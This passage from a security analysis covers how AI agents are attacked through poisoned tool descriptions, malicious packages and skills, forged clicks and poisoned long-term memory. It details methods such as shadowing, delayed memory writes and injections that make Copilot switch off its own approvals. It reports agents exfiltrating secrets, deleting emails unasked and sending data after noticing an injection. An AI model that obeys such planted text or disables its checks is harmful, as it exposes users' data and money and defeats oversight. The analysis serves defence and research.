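Malicious tool results are ordinary indirect injections, and the tool's supplier may not be involved. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) describes an attack called ContextCrush, in which a coding agent fetches documentation from a poisoned library. Hidden instructions in the documentation direct the agent to read local files and post their contents in a GitHub issue that the attacker controls. A tool's supplier can attack more directly, because it writes the tool's description and code.

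### Invariant Labs' poisoned calculator

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" for malicious instructions in a tool's description. The company built an MCP server with a tool that adds two numbers and connected it to Cursor, a coding agent. The tool's code only added the numbers, but its description included an instruction to read two files first and put their contents in a spare parameter. One file held the user's settings for other MCP servers, which often include passwords, and the other held a private key for logging in to other computers. Cursor's agent complied, so the malicious server received the contents of both files in what looked like a request to add two numbers.

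Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the dialogue box didn't show everything the agent was about to send, so the user could approve the sum without seeing that the call also included the key.

In a second experiment, Invariant connected Cursor to a trusted email server as well as the malicious one. The calculator's description now gave a false technical reason for sending all emails to the attacker's address. When the user asked for an email to someone else, the agent called the trusted email tool with the attacker's address as the recipient and never called the calculator. Researchers call this shadowing, and it is possible because the descriptions from every connected server share one context window. The log would show only a call to the trusted tool, so a reader would have to check the recipient to notice the attack. *MCPXKIT* (2025) later reported success rates above 70% for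 shadowing, though from only ten runs per test.

Invariant also warned of the "rug pull", in which a supplier rewrites a tool's description after the user has approved the tool. This is a form of the unannounced change that NSA describes.

The demonstration harmed nobody. Invariant showed that these attacks could work against a real product, but published no success rate.

### How often models obey a poisoned description

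*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is the first large benchmark of attacks that use poisoned tool descriptions. It contains 1,348 test cases built on 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. Across 20 model configurations, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, and 72.8% of the time against the most vulnerable model, OpenAI's o1-mini. Every model explicitly refused less than 3% of the time.

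Injections taken from tests of poisoned tool results almost never worked when placed in tool descriptions. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the injections containing only a command. A model reads a tool's description before it starts the user's task, so the text must also indicate when the command applies.

Those models are now old, and Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model produced the tool call the attacker wanted, without checking whether the call would cause harm. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) executed the calls. In July 2026 they tested 18 models through 11 agent frameworks, the libraries that developers use to connect models to tools, and through a direct connection with no framework. Each agent could read a folder containing a planted secret and was connected to two servers. One was legitimate, with tools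 for handling files and making web requests, and the other was malicious and offered one of 45 poisoned scenarios. A separate web server recorded any request that reached the attacker's address.

The attacks succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 completed tests (22.9%). The secret verifiably reached the attacker's address in only 255 of those, or 2.8% of all tests. The 2.8% figure understates the danger because in another 1,067 tests the agent called a tool on the malicious server itself. The researchers had set up those tools to record the call and send nothing on, but a real attacker running that server would have received whatever the agent put in the call.

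The choice of model made the largest difference. Claude Fable 5 was vulnerable in 0.4% of its tests, Claude Opus 4.8 in 1.5%, GPT-5.5 in 12.4% and Amazon Nova Pro in 49.7%. Newer models were not always safer. Mistral Large 3 was vulnerable in 43.7% of its tests, twice the rate of Mistral Large 2. Claude Sonnet 5 failed only ten times, but in four of those it identified the injection in writing and then sent the data anyway.

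DeepSeek-R1 scored over 60% in the MCPTox tests and 3.6% in these, so a model's rate on one benchmark does not reliably predict its rate on another. Part of the gap may come from counting only calls that ran, which would make a model that is bad at using tools look safe.

None of the frameworks checked the descriptions. Nine of the twelve set-ups, including the direct connection, had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, which suggests that most frameworks add no protection. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, because it rejects two tools with the same name, and AG2 had a rate of 4.6% because it rarely completed the outgoing request. Neither behaviour was meant as a defence. Shaikh and Montaruli made five disclosures to four vendors, who rejected all of them.

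The 45 scenarios were fixed in advance, so a rate of 0.4% doesn't show how Fable 5 would perform against an adaptive attack. Better models can't fix every weakness, either. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested tools that web pages offer to visiting agents. Persuasive descriptions misled newer models somewhat less often than older ones, but attacks on tool registration still worked nearly every time.

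### A package that copied every email

A malicious tool can steal users' data even if the model ignores every injected instruction, as the postmark-mcp package did. Postmark, a service for sending email, publishes an official MCP server. An outside developer put a copy on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, under the same name. According to the security company Koi, the first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September 2025, added a line of code that sent a blind copy of each email to the developer's address.

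The tool's description was accurate, and the model used the tool correctly. Each email reached its intended recipient and the tool returned a success message, so nothing malicious entered the context window.

It is unclear how many emails the developer obtained. Koi estimated 3,000 to 15,000 a day from about 300 organisations, which it called a guess based on 1,500 downloads a week and the assumption that a fifth were in use. It did not name any victims. Paubox, an email security provider, reports a total of 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared from npm, but some were probably of harmless versions, and one user may download a package several times. The entry *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) in OSV, an open vulnerability database, confirms that version 1.0.16 stole email data.

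The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him. That prevented new installations, but copies already on users' machines could keep sending him the users' emails until someone uninstalled the copies.

### An attacker's code in an official release

In July 2025, users of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant that runs inside a code editor, got malicious code from the real supplier, not from an imitation like postmark-mcp. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that an access token in the extension's build system had more permissions than it needed. An attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and the build system automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

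The added code ran when the extension started, and Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* describes it as an attempt to call Amazon Q's command-line agent. According to Help Net Security, the code was meant to instruct that agent to wipe the user's files and cloud resources. A few lines could direct an agent that already had the user's permissions, so the attacker didn't have to write a program to find and delete the data.

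A syntax error stopped the call from working. AWS found no changes to customers' systems, withdrew the release and replaced it with version 1.85.0. The attacker's mistake is the reason no damage to customers was reported, since the code had already passed through every step between the repository and the user.

### Skills

A skill can contain code, but its instructions alone are often enough to do harm. An agent loads a skill in order to follow it, so a rule against following instructions in retrieved text gives little protection. The model has to detect that a particular instruction is harmful, even though skills normally contain instructions.

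That may be why malicious skills succeeded so often in a test by Yang and colleagues, which Vaughan (2026) summarises in *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain*. The team tried 2,826 malicious skills on two coding agents and reported success rates of about 96% on Gemini CLI and 72% to 74% on Qwen Code.

Skills are also harder to investigate after an incident than MCP tools. The security company Noma, whose research Help Net Security reports, points out that a defender can log what an agent sends to an MCP tool and what the tool returns. With a skill, the log may show that the agent loaded it and later deleted a file, but not whether the skill caused the deletion.

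Attackers have already published malicious skills. For *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at the security company Snyk examined 3,984 skills from public marketplaces. They confirmed 76 malicious payloads, including some that installed malware or stole data. Several of the malicious skills were still available when the study was published. They also found at least one critical security issue in 13.4% of all the skills they examined, though that category includes much more than malicious code.

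### What Ox Security counted

Ox Security, which sells security products, examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026 for a report called *Plug and Pray*. They came from npm, its Python equivalent PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills. Infosecurity Magazine gives the main results for the components that Ox flagged as suspicious:

| Finding | Flagged MCP servers | Flagged skills |
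|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | 26% |
| Code that runs on installation or import | 16% | 0% |

These are percentages of the flagged components, not of everything Ox examined. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't report how many servers or skills were flagged, so its figures can't be used to estimate how common malicious ones are. Live in the Future reports a rough rate for skills from the antivirus company ESET, which scanned nearly 900,000 and blocked just over 3,000 as malicious, or about 0.3%. The table is more useful as evidence that a scanner looking only for malicious code would miss many malicious skills.

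Ox also found that 82% were malicious in the first version it observed. The magazine lists this figure with others about MCP servers but does not make clear whether it covers only flagged servers or all flagged components. The first version Ox observed may not have been the first one published. If Ox had first seen postmark-mcp at version 1.0.16, the package would have counted towards the 82% despite its 15 clean versions. But someone installing it for the first time that week would, like Ox, have had no earlier version to compare.

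### What pinning, signing and review can catch

Pinning fixes a tool to an approved version, preferably by recording a hash of its code and description. A signed manifest lists a tool's files and descriptions and carries the publisher's digital signature. Pinning, signed manifests and reviews of the descriptions each leave some attacks possible.

| Attack | Pinning | Signed manifest | Review of descriptions |
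|---|---|---|---|
| Description poisoned from the start | No | No, if the attacker is the publisher | Sometimes |
| Description changed after approval | Yes | No, if the attacker is the publisher | Sometimes, if repeated |
| postmark-mcp | Yes, until the user updates | Yes, if the user insists on Postmark's signature | No |
| Amazon Q 1.84.0 | Yes, until the user updates | Probably not, as it was an official release | No |
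| Code changed on the publisher's server | No | No | No |

Invariant Labs recommended pinning in its first warning and ten days later released a scanner that looks for rug pulls and poisoned descriptions (*Introducing MCP-Scan*, 2025). Pinning delays security fixes as well as attacks, so someone has to review each update and update the pin. Many users skip this work. Noma found MCP servers configured to fetch the latest version every time the agent loads them, whereas skills are usually static files that change only when the user updates them. Plugins, which bundle skills with other components, can change more easily. Red Hat (2026) describes coding-agent plugins with no pinned version or hash, so reinstalling one fetches whatever its repository then contains.

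Pinning a plugin to an approved version protects users only if the agent enforces the pin. In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reported that four major coding agents, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, requested the approved version of a plugin but didn't verify that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore supply different code while the pin appeared intact. AIR, which sells a plugin marketplace, advises users to update their agents, because a marketplace can't fully fix the flaw.

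Change detection misses a tool that was already malicious when the user first approved it, a limit it shares with hashing a model file. Alfred and Bob (2026) acknowledge in *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools* that their scanner would record a poisoned description as the trusted version and raise an alarm only if someone later removed the poison.

It also fails when the code runs on the publisher's server. The application receives the tool's name, description, schema and results, and can hash the first three. The publisher can change the code while leaving those three the same. If postmark-mcp had been a hosted service, the extra line would have affected every user at once, with no new version to refuse. Ox found that 67% of MCP servers ran on infrastructure their publishers controlled. Signing the manifest wouldn't help, because the manifest would still be accurate.

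Registries can check who publishes a tool and remove malicious tools. Nesbitt (2026) describes attackers registering names that differ by one character from a popular package's name, or names that models tend to invent when they write code. A legitimate entry can also become unsafe after it is listed. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* covers an earlier Ox study of three registries, in which over 2% of 5,095 server hostnames no longer worked. Some of these were for sale, so a buyer could have impersonated the original server. AIR claims to have used the repositories behind 925 skills to take control of them while they were already in use.

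Many MCP servers are npm packages and can use the controls that npm gradually adopted, such as signing and records of where a package was built. SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* therefore goes too far when it argues that the agent ecosystem has none of these controls. But applications also get tools elsewhere. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) names six registries, and removing a tool from one doesn't remove it from the rest. Ox could identify a source owner for 93% of npm packages but only 70% of MCP servers.

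Reviewing tool descriptions is easy but unreliable. Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner, which searches for suspicious patterns, rejected 20 of their 45 poisoned scenarios and 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Alfred and Bob's scanner caught all 20 test attacks and raised no false alarms on 42 real tools, but they had planted the attacks themselves. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Subverting Tool Arguments*, found that length limits weaken older attacks, but short poisoned descriptions that read naturally can still pass the filters. A human reviewer may notice what a pattern search misses if the application shows the whole description rather than a summary.

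For a tool that handles sensitive data such as company email, the safest of these options is to review the code and then run a pinned copy on the company's own machines. A reviewer of postmark-mcp 1.0.16 would have needed to spot one added line. Each update takes staff time to review, and this option isn't available for a service that only its publisher can run.

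## Who authorises a tool call

A company can review every line of its email tool's code and still leak data through it, because a tool that works correctly will send whatever message a hijacked model requests. The harm depends on what the software around the tool allows.

### From generated text to effect

The tool call that the assistant's model produces for emailing Dana is only text until the application acts on it. The application splits the text into a tool name and parameters, and rejects it if the format is wrong. It then checks the parameters against the tool's schema. For example, it checks that the recipient is an email address, but an attacker's address would also pass.

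Next, the application attaches a credential, such as an access token that the employee granted when connecting the mailbox. The model normally doesn't see this credential. The mail server checks that the token is valid and covers sending mail, and then sends the message.

The model therefore only proposes the call, and other software authorises it. An attacker who hijacks the model can completely control the proposal, but the email is sent only if every later check passes. If the token only permits reading mail, no injection can make the server send a message with it.

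These permissions limit the harm a hijacked agent can do, but developers can easily underestimate how much they still allow. Permission to read files and permission to send email may each look harmless, but together they let the agent send the files to a stranger. The limit disappears if the agent can change its own permissions.

### Hardy's compiler and the stranger's email

David C's description of a model as a confused deputy takes its term from Hardy's 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*. The paper describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare's engineers gave it permission to write there, but the same directory held the company's billing records. One customer named the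 billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

The customer had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did. The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and could not specify to the operating system which one to use. Hardy points out that the code for writing debugging output was correct when it was written, and became unsafe when someone later gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated purpose.

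Tymshare first added a way for the compiler to choose between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, references that identify a file and authorise their holder to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer with no capability for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it, because a filename alone would not authorise access.

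An agent that reads email can misuse its user's authority in the same way. In August 2025, Anthropic described a test of its browser agent in which an email posed as a request from the user's employer to delete messages for "mailbox hygiene". The agent deleted the user's emails without asking. The sender had no access to the mailbox, but the agent acted through the user's logged-in browser, so the mail service had no grounds to refuse the deletions. Anthropic's later defences stopped this particular attack.

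Capabilities help an agent less than they help a compiler. The compiler's code fixes which capability it uses for each job, but an agent's model makes that choice, and untrusted text can influence it. If the agent holds one capability for replying to a message and another for deleting the mailbox, an attacker can hijack it into using the wrong one. The application therefore has to withhold any capability the task doesn't need, or apply rules based on where the data behind a call came from.

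### What a call can do

An agent's permissions are easier to judge by their worst effects than by the names of its tools.

| Effect | Example | What determines the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Reading data | Opening customer files | Whether the data can then reach the attacker |
| Changing records | Replacing a supplier's bank details | Whether anyone notices, and whether an earlier version exists |
| Moving money | Paying an invoice | Whether the bank can recover the payment |
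| Running code | Executing a command on a laptop | Everything the account running the command can reach |
| Acting on physical devices | Starting a machine or unlocking a door | What the device can do before someone stops it |

NVIDIA also lists messages sent in a trusted person's name, which can harm people who have never used the agent. Agents' control of physical devices is a growing concern. Claude Marketplaces' *Claude in Chrome opens to everyone* (2026) reports that Anthropic has previewed a standard that would let agents operate laboratory and manufacturing equipment.

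One effect can lead to another. An attacker who can run code may be able to cause all the other effects too, if the machine stores the right passwords. Changing a record can be just as serious when the record is a settings file.

### Copilot could turn off its own approvals

In 2025, GitHub Copilot in Microsoft's VS Code editor could edit files in a user's project without asking, but it normally needed the user's approval to run a command. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* explains how an injection could get around that approval by making Copilot edit the project's file of editor settings, one of which turned off all of Copilot's confirmations. That setting was experimental but present in ordinary installations.

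The attack began when Copilot read planted text in source code, a web page or a tool's result. The text made Copilot change the setting, and the editor saved the change to disk immediately, without waiting for review. Copilot then stopped asking for approval, so the injection could make it run any command. One demonstration opened the calculator, and another connected the computer to a server that let an attacker control it. Embrace The Red also hid the instructions in invisible characters, but this worked less reliably.

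Hardy's compiler failed in much the same way. The agent's permission to edit project files was reasonable until one of those files also controlled its approvals. Blocking edits to that file would not have been enough, because Embrace The Red found others that could lead to running code, including a list of automated tasks and other coding agents' settings. Hardy had rejected a similar fix for the compiler because the billing file was not the only sensitive file in its directory.

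Embrace The Red recommends that a person approve every file edit. This would have stopped the attack if the person had read each edit, but a coding agent may make hundreds. Storing approval settings where the agent's process can't write would protect them without adding approval prompts.

Embrace The Red reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft fixed it that August. In MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), the flaw's entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation at the time of its assessment. GCVE's *CVE-2025-53773* classifies the flaw as command injection, which means the program fails to neutralise dangerous input. That label is accurate, but it may lead developers to filter the input when restricting what the agent can write is more dependable.

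The first fix may have been incomplete. Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* reproduces a November 2025 post in which a researcher claimed to have bypassed that fix and said Microsoft had issued another under CVE-2025-64660.

### Claude for Chrome accepted forged clicks

The Copilot flaw let an agent change the rules for approval. A flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, let another program impersonate the user giving it instructions. The agent runs as a browser extension and can use websites where the user is already logged in.

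The problem began with an earlier flaw called ClaudeBleed, which the security company LayerX reported to Anthropic on 27 April 2026. According to Shrivastava, in *Claude's Chrome extension vulnerable to exploitation despite a fix*, Claude for Chrome accepted commands from any script running on claude.ai without checking whether Anthropic had written it. Another extension could therefore put its own script on that page and send Claude any prompt. Anthropic responded by limiting these outside requests to nine fixed tasks.

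Manifold Security then found that an extension could still start those nine tasks. Claude for Chrome waits for a click on a particular page element and loads the task named in that element (The Hacker News, 2026). Browsers mark each click to show whether a person or a script produced it, but Claude for Chrome didn't check the mark. An extension with access to claude.ai could therefore create the element, choose a task and forge the click.

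Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. Three more operate other companies' sites, and TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* (2026) reports that one of these can change sales leads in Salesforce. By default, the user still had to approve the task in a dialogue box, but it ran immediately if the user had turned on "Act without asking". Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in the other.

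The attack is a confused deputy problem in Hardy's original sense, because the rogue extension had no permission to use Gmail and used Claude's instead. Manifold classified it as indirect prompt injection, but that label doesn't fit well, since Anthropic wrote the prompts for all nine tasks and the model never read any text from the attacker. Training the model against injections would not have helped, and Manifold got the same result with Opus, Sonnet and Fable. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) notes that Anthropic's list of tasks limited what an extension could ask for but didn't restrict who could ask.

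Manifold also found that Claude's side panel would skip permission checks if its web address contained a certain parameter. An attacker could not set that parameter directly, so exploiting this weakness would require another flaw.

Manifold reported both problems on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and then closed both reports. It said the forged clicks were covered by the ClaudeBleed report, which "remains open pending a complete fix". But the relevant code was unchanged in version 1.0.80, released on 7 July, so users were still exposed. Manifold says one added line would reject forged clicks. Anthropic also said that only its own extension set the parameter, for tasks the user had already agreed to run unattended. That answer is reasonable for now, but it depends on nobody finding a way to alter the address. The Hacker News unpacked version 1.0.80 and confirmed both findings.

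Anthropic had not responded publicly by 14 July. It released version 1.0.81 on 16 July, but according to Punto Informatico's *Claude per Chrome consente di eseguire azioni pericolose*, it was unclear whether that version fixed the flaw.

Anthropic made the extension generally available on 26 August. Its announcement, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, describes a new classifier that compares each planned action with the user's original request and blocks any that don't match. The announcement doesn't mention forged clicks. If a forged click can still start a task, the classifier may not help, because the click would supply the request used for comparison. For example, if a forged click started the Gmail task, reading Gmail would match the request.

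Other flaws have let attackers cross the same boundary. The Cloud Security Alliance describes one from March 2026 that let any website send prompts to Claude for Chrome as if the user had typed them. In *ThisBash Escape*, Weizman found that a browser extension able to control claude.ai could make Anthropic's desktop agent run code, even on a different computer signed in to the same account. Anthropic is retiring the feature that allowed this, but Weizman argues that other features let a web page command the desktop agent in a similar way.

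### One payment under five controls

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to pay the printing firm's latest invoice, which is for $1,200. While looking for the invoice, the assistant reads an attacker's email that hijacks it into proposing a payment of $4,800 to the attacker's account. If the payment tool accepts any account and amount, and its credential covers all the company's payments, the payment goes through.

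A narrow payment tool might accept only an invoice number and look up the payee and amount in the company's accounts. The model could not then enter an attacker's account number. A hijacked agent could still pay a genuine invoice too early, or twice if nothing checks for that. The employee would need another way to make payments that have no invoice.

**A short-lived, task-specific credential** could permit one payment of up to $1,200 to the printing firm's account within the next ten minutes. The payment service would refuse the attacker's request, whatever the agent proposed. The time limit matters less than the limits on payee and amount, because a hijacked agent can act within seconds, but it makes a stolen credential less useful. Ordinary software has to issue the credential before the agent reads any emails, perhaps after the employee picks the invoice from a list. If a hijacked agent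 could request the credential, the attacker would choose what it covered.

**Server-side validation** means the payments server checks each request itself before paying. Here it would look for an approved, unpaid invoice with the same payee and amount, find none for $4,800, and refuse the payment. Varda's flights server lacked such a check. The check also works when the request comes from another compromised program, and it requires no action from the employee.

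But validation depends on the accuracy of the records it uses. If the agent can also edit supplier details, the attacker can make it replace the printing firm's account number and then pay the genuine $1,200 invoice. The payment would pass the server's checks because it would match the altered records. As with Copilot, the agent would have changed the information that was supposed to limit it. A token that named the firm's real account number would still block this payment if the service issued it before the change.

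**A sandbox** restricts which files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach. It would stop an agent that can run code from finding a bank password on the computer and contacting the bank directly, which would bypass every check in the payment tool. It could also have kept Copilot's commands away from the rest of the developer's machine. It would not stop the $4,800 payment, because the developers deliberately gave the agent access to the payment tool. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, since someone has to configure each new capability.

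With **human approval**, the employee sees the payee, account number and amount before the money moves. Someone expecting to pay $1,200 would probably question $4,800, but might not notice a changed account number beside the right name and amount. An attacker who can influence any of the text on the approval screen can also mislead the employee.

Approval must apply to one exact call, so that a "yes" to one payment can't authorise another. LayerX found that the ClaudeBleed flaw let a script supply the user's consent, because Claude for Chrome did not firmly tie each approval to a specific action.

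For payments, server-side validation is the best place to start because it covers every route to the server. It needs to be combined with a separate restriction on who can edit supplier details, and the agent that makes the payments should not be able to edit them.

### How carefully people approve

Approval is the easiest of these controls to add. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, and the newsletter Resilient Cyber had earlier quoted an Anthropic figure of 93%. Most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic says, so even someone who read every prompt closely might approve nearly as many.

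A test with commands known to be dangerous gives better evidence. According to Hyrax, testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its rate stayed the same throughout the session.

Anthropic used these results to justify approving commands automatically by default. It ran the comparison itself and has a commercial interest in the outcome, because users get more work out of an agent that doesn't stop for approval. Even so, the gap is large, and the fall from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue. The classifier still missed 116 dangerous commands, so it is not an enforced limit.

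Opus 5's perfect score in Anthropic's August browser tests depended on the browser classifier and a separate scan of web content. Without these defences, 3.8% of the injections that reached the model succeeded. With them, 0.3% still succeeded against Claude Fable 5. @IT's *Claudeがブラウザを自律操作する「Claude in Chrome」一般提供* (2026) reports that the red team wrote the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7. The attacks were probably not adapted to the new classifier, so the result is weak evidence of how well the defences would stop an attacker who has studied the classifier.

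People may review more carefully when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Hyrax reports that users of the coding agent reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work, and infers that they read plans closely. Some rejected plans must have been safe but not what the user wanted, so the figure doesn't measure how well people detect attacks.

Anthropic's browser agent now works this way. The classifier handles routine actions, but Digital Trends' *Claude can now pull data from your browser tabs* reports that the agent still asks before it makes a purchase or shares personal information. An employee is more likely to check the account number on the printing firm's payment when that payment is the only thing they are asked to approve than when they also get fifty prompts for opening pages and reading emails.

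## Poisoned memory that survives the session

Each new session normally starts with an empty context window, so an attacker's email stops influencing the assistant once the session ends. But if the assistant saves part of the email to long-term memory, that text can return to the context weeks later, while the user is working on something else, and the attacker doesn't have to send anything again.

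An application with memory does three things. It writes selected information to a store, keeps it between sessions, and retrieves some of it for later requests. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, express this in two equations:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

U is the user's first request, including any document that comes with it, and M is the memory store at that point. W selects what to write to memory, producing the updated store M′. When the user makes a later request U′, R retrieves memories from M′ and the model G produces the reply y. The attacker controls only the document in U but can use it to change y, the reply to a request the attacker never sees.

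### How a stranger's claim loses its source

Suppose an attacker emails the employee to say that Dana has a new address. The assistant reads the email and saves a note giving that address as Dana's, without recording who supplied the address. Next month the employee asks the assistant to send Dana the signed contract, and the assistant finds the note and sends the contract to the attacker.

The assistant's note omits where the information came from. The email had a sender, and a cautious model might have treated it as untrusted, but the note looks like information the assistant already had. If the attacker's email had described a preference, the note might begin "The user prefers", as though the employee had said so.

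Some applications then give the note more authority than the email had, although model suppliers assign both the lowest level of authority. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hermes, an open-source agent, copies its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of each session. An attacker's text can therefore move from the lowest level of authority to one of the highest without the attacker having to defeat any check.

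Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested attacks like the one on Dana's address. They gave five memory agents a simulated week of office emails and meetings, then sent each one a malicious email or calendar invitation. Across 16 scenarios and four models, the agents stored the malicious content about 98% of the time. When the user later made a matching request, the agents acted on it about 60% of the time.

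The 98% is high mostly because these agents tend to save every message they process. Affecting later sessions depends more on the attacker's skill. Torres and colleagues reworded each malicious email to resemble the request they expected the user to make, much as attackers do with documents planted in a RAG database. Ordinary prompt injections from AgentDojo got into memory about as often but affected later sessions at most 16.7% of the time, partly because searches rarely returned them.

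ExpeL was the least vulnerable agent, acting on the poisoned memory in 28% to 63% of tests, depending on the model. It stores examples of past tasks, and the researchers think the model treats an example as less authoritative than a fact.

### Four ways to write a memory

Dash and colleagues identify four channels through which agents write to long-term memory. The channels differ in what triggers a write and what determines the stored text.

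| Channel | What starts the write | What determines the text | How an attacker can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A command to remember something | The command | A web page tells the agent to remember that the user prefers to skip a login check |
| Standing policy | New content that seems to fit a rule such as "save relevant information" | The model's judgement | A document presents a false company procedure as fact |
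| Summarising when the context fills | A length limit or the end of a session | The summarising prompt and the model | A document repeats a false claim in different words so that it seems important |
| Turning experience into a skill | A completed task that looks reusable | The model's judgement | A file leads the agent through a task that includes a download from the attacker's server |

An explicit instruction to save a memory is the easiest form of memory poisoning to detect because it contains a command such as "remember" or "from now on". An attacker can delay the write by telling the agent to save the entry only if the user says "yes" or "sure". The agent then asks the user an ordinary question and saves the entry when the user answers with either word.

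If developers give an agent a standing policy to save whatever seems important, an attacker can poison its memory without using a command. A false statement about the company's network only has to seem important to be saved. Training the model to ignore commands in documents doesn't prevent this, or stop false facts in a RAG database from misleading it, because there is no command to ignore.

An attacker can also influence when an agent summarises. A long document uses up the context window, so the agent may summarise while the window still contains the false claim. The prompts used for summarising usually don't require the model to separate the user's words from a stranger's.

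Skills are the most dangerous entries because the agent follows them as procedures. An attacker who can get the agent to write a malicious skill doesn't need to publish one. Hermes also revises its skills after using them, and it counts a step as valid if it ran without an error. A malicious download that finishes normally would pass that test every time, and later steps might come to depend on it.

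### From SpAIware to recommendation poisoning

In September 2024, Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, demonstrated an attack he called SpAIware, in which an untrusted web page made ChatGPT's Mac app save instructions to its memory. From then on, the app sent the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to Rehberger's server, even in new conversations. OpenAI blocked this way of sending data out of the app, but a web page could still write to memory. In February 2025, Rehberger used the delayed version of the attack to write to Google Gemini's memory.

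Companies have since tried a milder version on real users. Microsoft's February 2026 report, *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, describes websites with buttons that offer to summarise a page with an AI assistant. The button opens the assistant with a prompt already filled in, which contains both a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies.

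Those are attempts, and the count doesn't show how many assistants saved the entry or changed a recommendation because of it. But the method gets around the otherwise sensible rule of saving memories only when the user asks. The company's text in the button arrives as the user's own message, so an assistant following that rule would still save it.

### Retrieved when relevant or loaded every time

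A poisoned entry causes harm only if the application writes it, later retrieves it, and then acts on it. The probability of harm from one attempt and one later request is therefore

P(harm) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(acted on | retrieved).

The middle term depends on how the application loads memories from its store. Some applications select memories that seem relevant to the current request, either by comparing embeddings or by having another model choose. Others load every memory each time, which makes the middle term 1.

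Pulipaka and colleagues measured all three terms. They hid false memories in documents such as news articles, legal filings and code, using a template that works with many documents and many different false memories. One language model proposed versions of the template and another criticised those that failed. The researchers then gave each assistant a new task that was either related or unrelated to the false memory. These are the results for GPT-5.5 with memories meant to make an agent take a harmful action:

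| Later request | How memory reaches the model | Written | Retrieved | Acted on | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | A model selects entries | 79.0% | 98.7% | 83.3% | 65.0% |
| Related | All entries loaded | 79.0% | 100% | 78.5% | 62.0% |
| Unrelated | A model selects entries | 85.0% | 20.0% | 11.8% | 2.0% |
| Unrelated | All entries loaded | 85.0% | 100% | 12.9% | 11.0% |

Selecting entries reduced harm on unrelated requests from 11 cases in 100 to 2. It made little difference on related requests, where a good selector should return an entry about the task but cannot detect that the entry is false. An attacker who wants to redirect invoices mainly needs the false entry to appear when the user sends an invoice.

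Searching by embeddings was much less selective than using a model. In a store of 40 to 60 memories, a search that returned only five included the poisoned action for 98% or 99% of unrelated requests. The researchers think this is because instructions about files and servers resemble almost any request to an agent. The same search returned false personal preferences for only 3% to 6% of unrelated requests. An application that appears to retrieve memories by relevance may therefore load poisoned actions nearly every time.

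A low value for any one term protects the user. When the assistants wrote their own memories, GPT-5.5 saved 91.5% of the false memories about actions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5%. But when the researchers put such a memory into the store and the application retrieved it, Sonnet acted on it in 60% of related tasks. Sonnet's protection therefore came mostly from the first term, the rate at which false memories were saved. The same was true when a separate program read the conversation and chose what to save, because it stored only 5.5% of the false memories about actions.

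Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 worked on each. They chose attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the test confirms that the method works on real products but doesn't measure how often a new attack would succeed.

### Agents that remember more are easier to poison

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 test cases, to compare two agents. They counted an attack as successful if the malicious instruction, or a paraphrase of it, was in the agent's memory after the session. They then started a new session with a related request. The "retrieval success rate" (RSR) is the share of successfully written entries that changed the agent's behaviour in the new session. Despite its name, RSR combines the last two terms of the formula.

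The attack success rate averaged 50.46% and the RSR averaged 41.05%, but the results differed greatly between agents. In the table, "both" is the product of the two rates for each attack.

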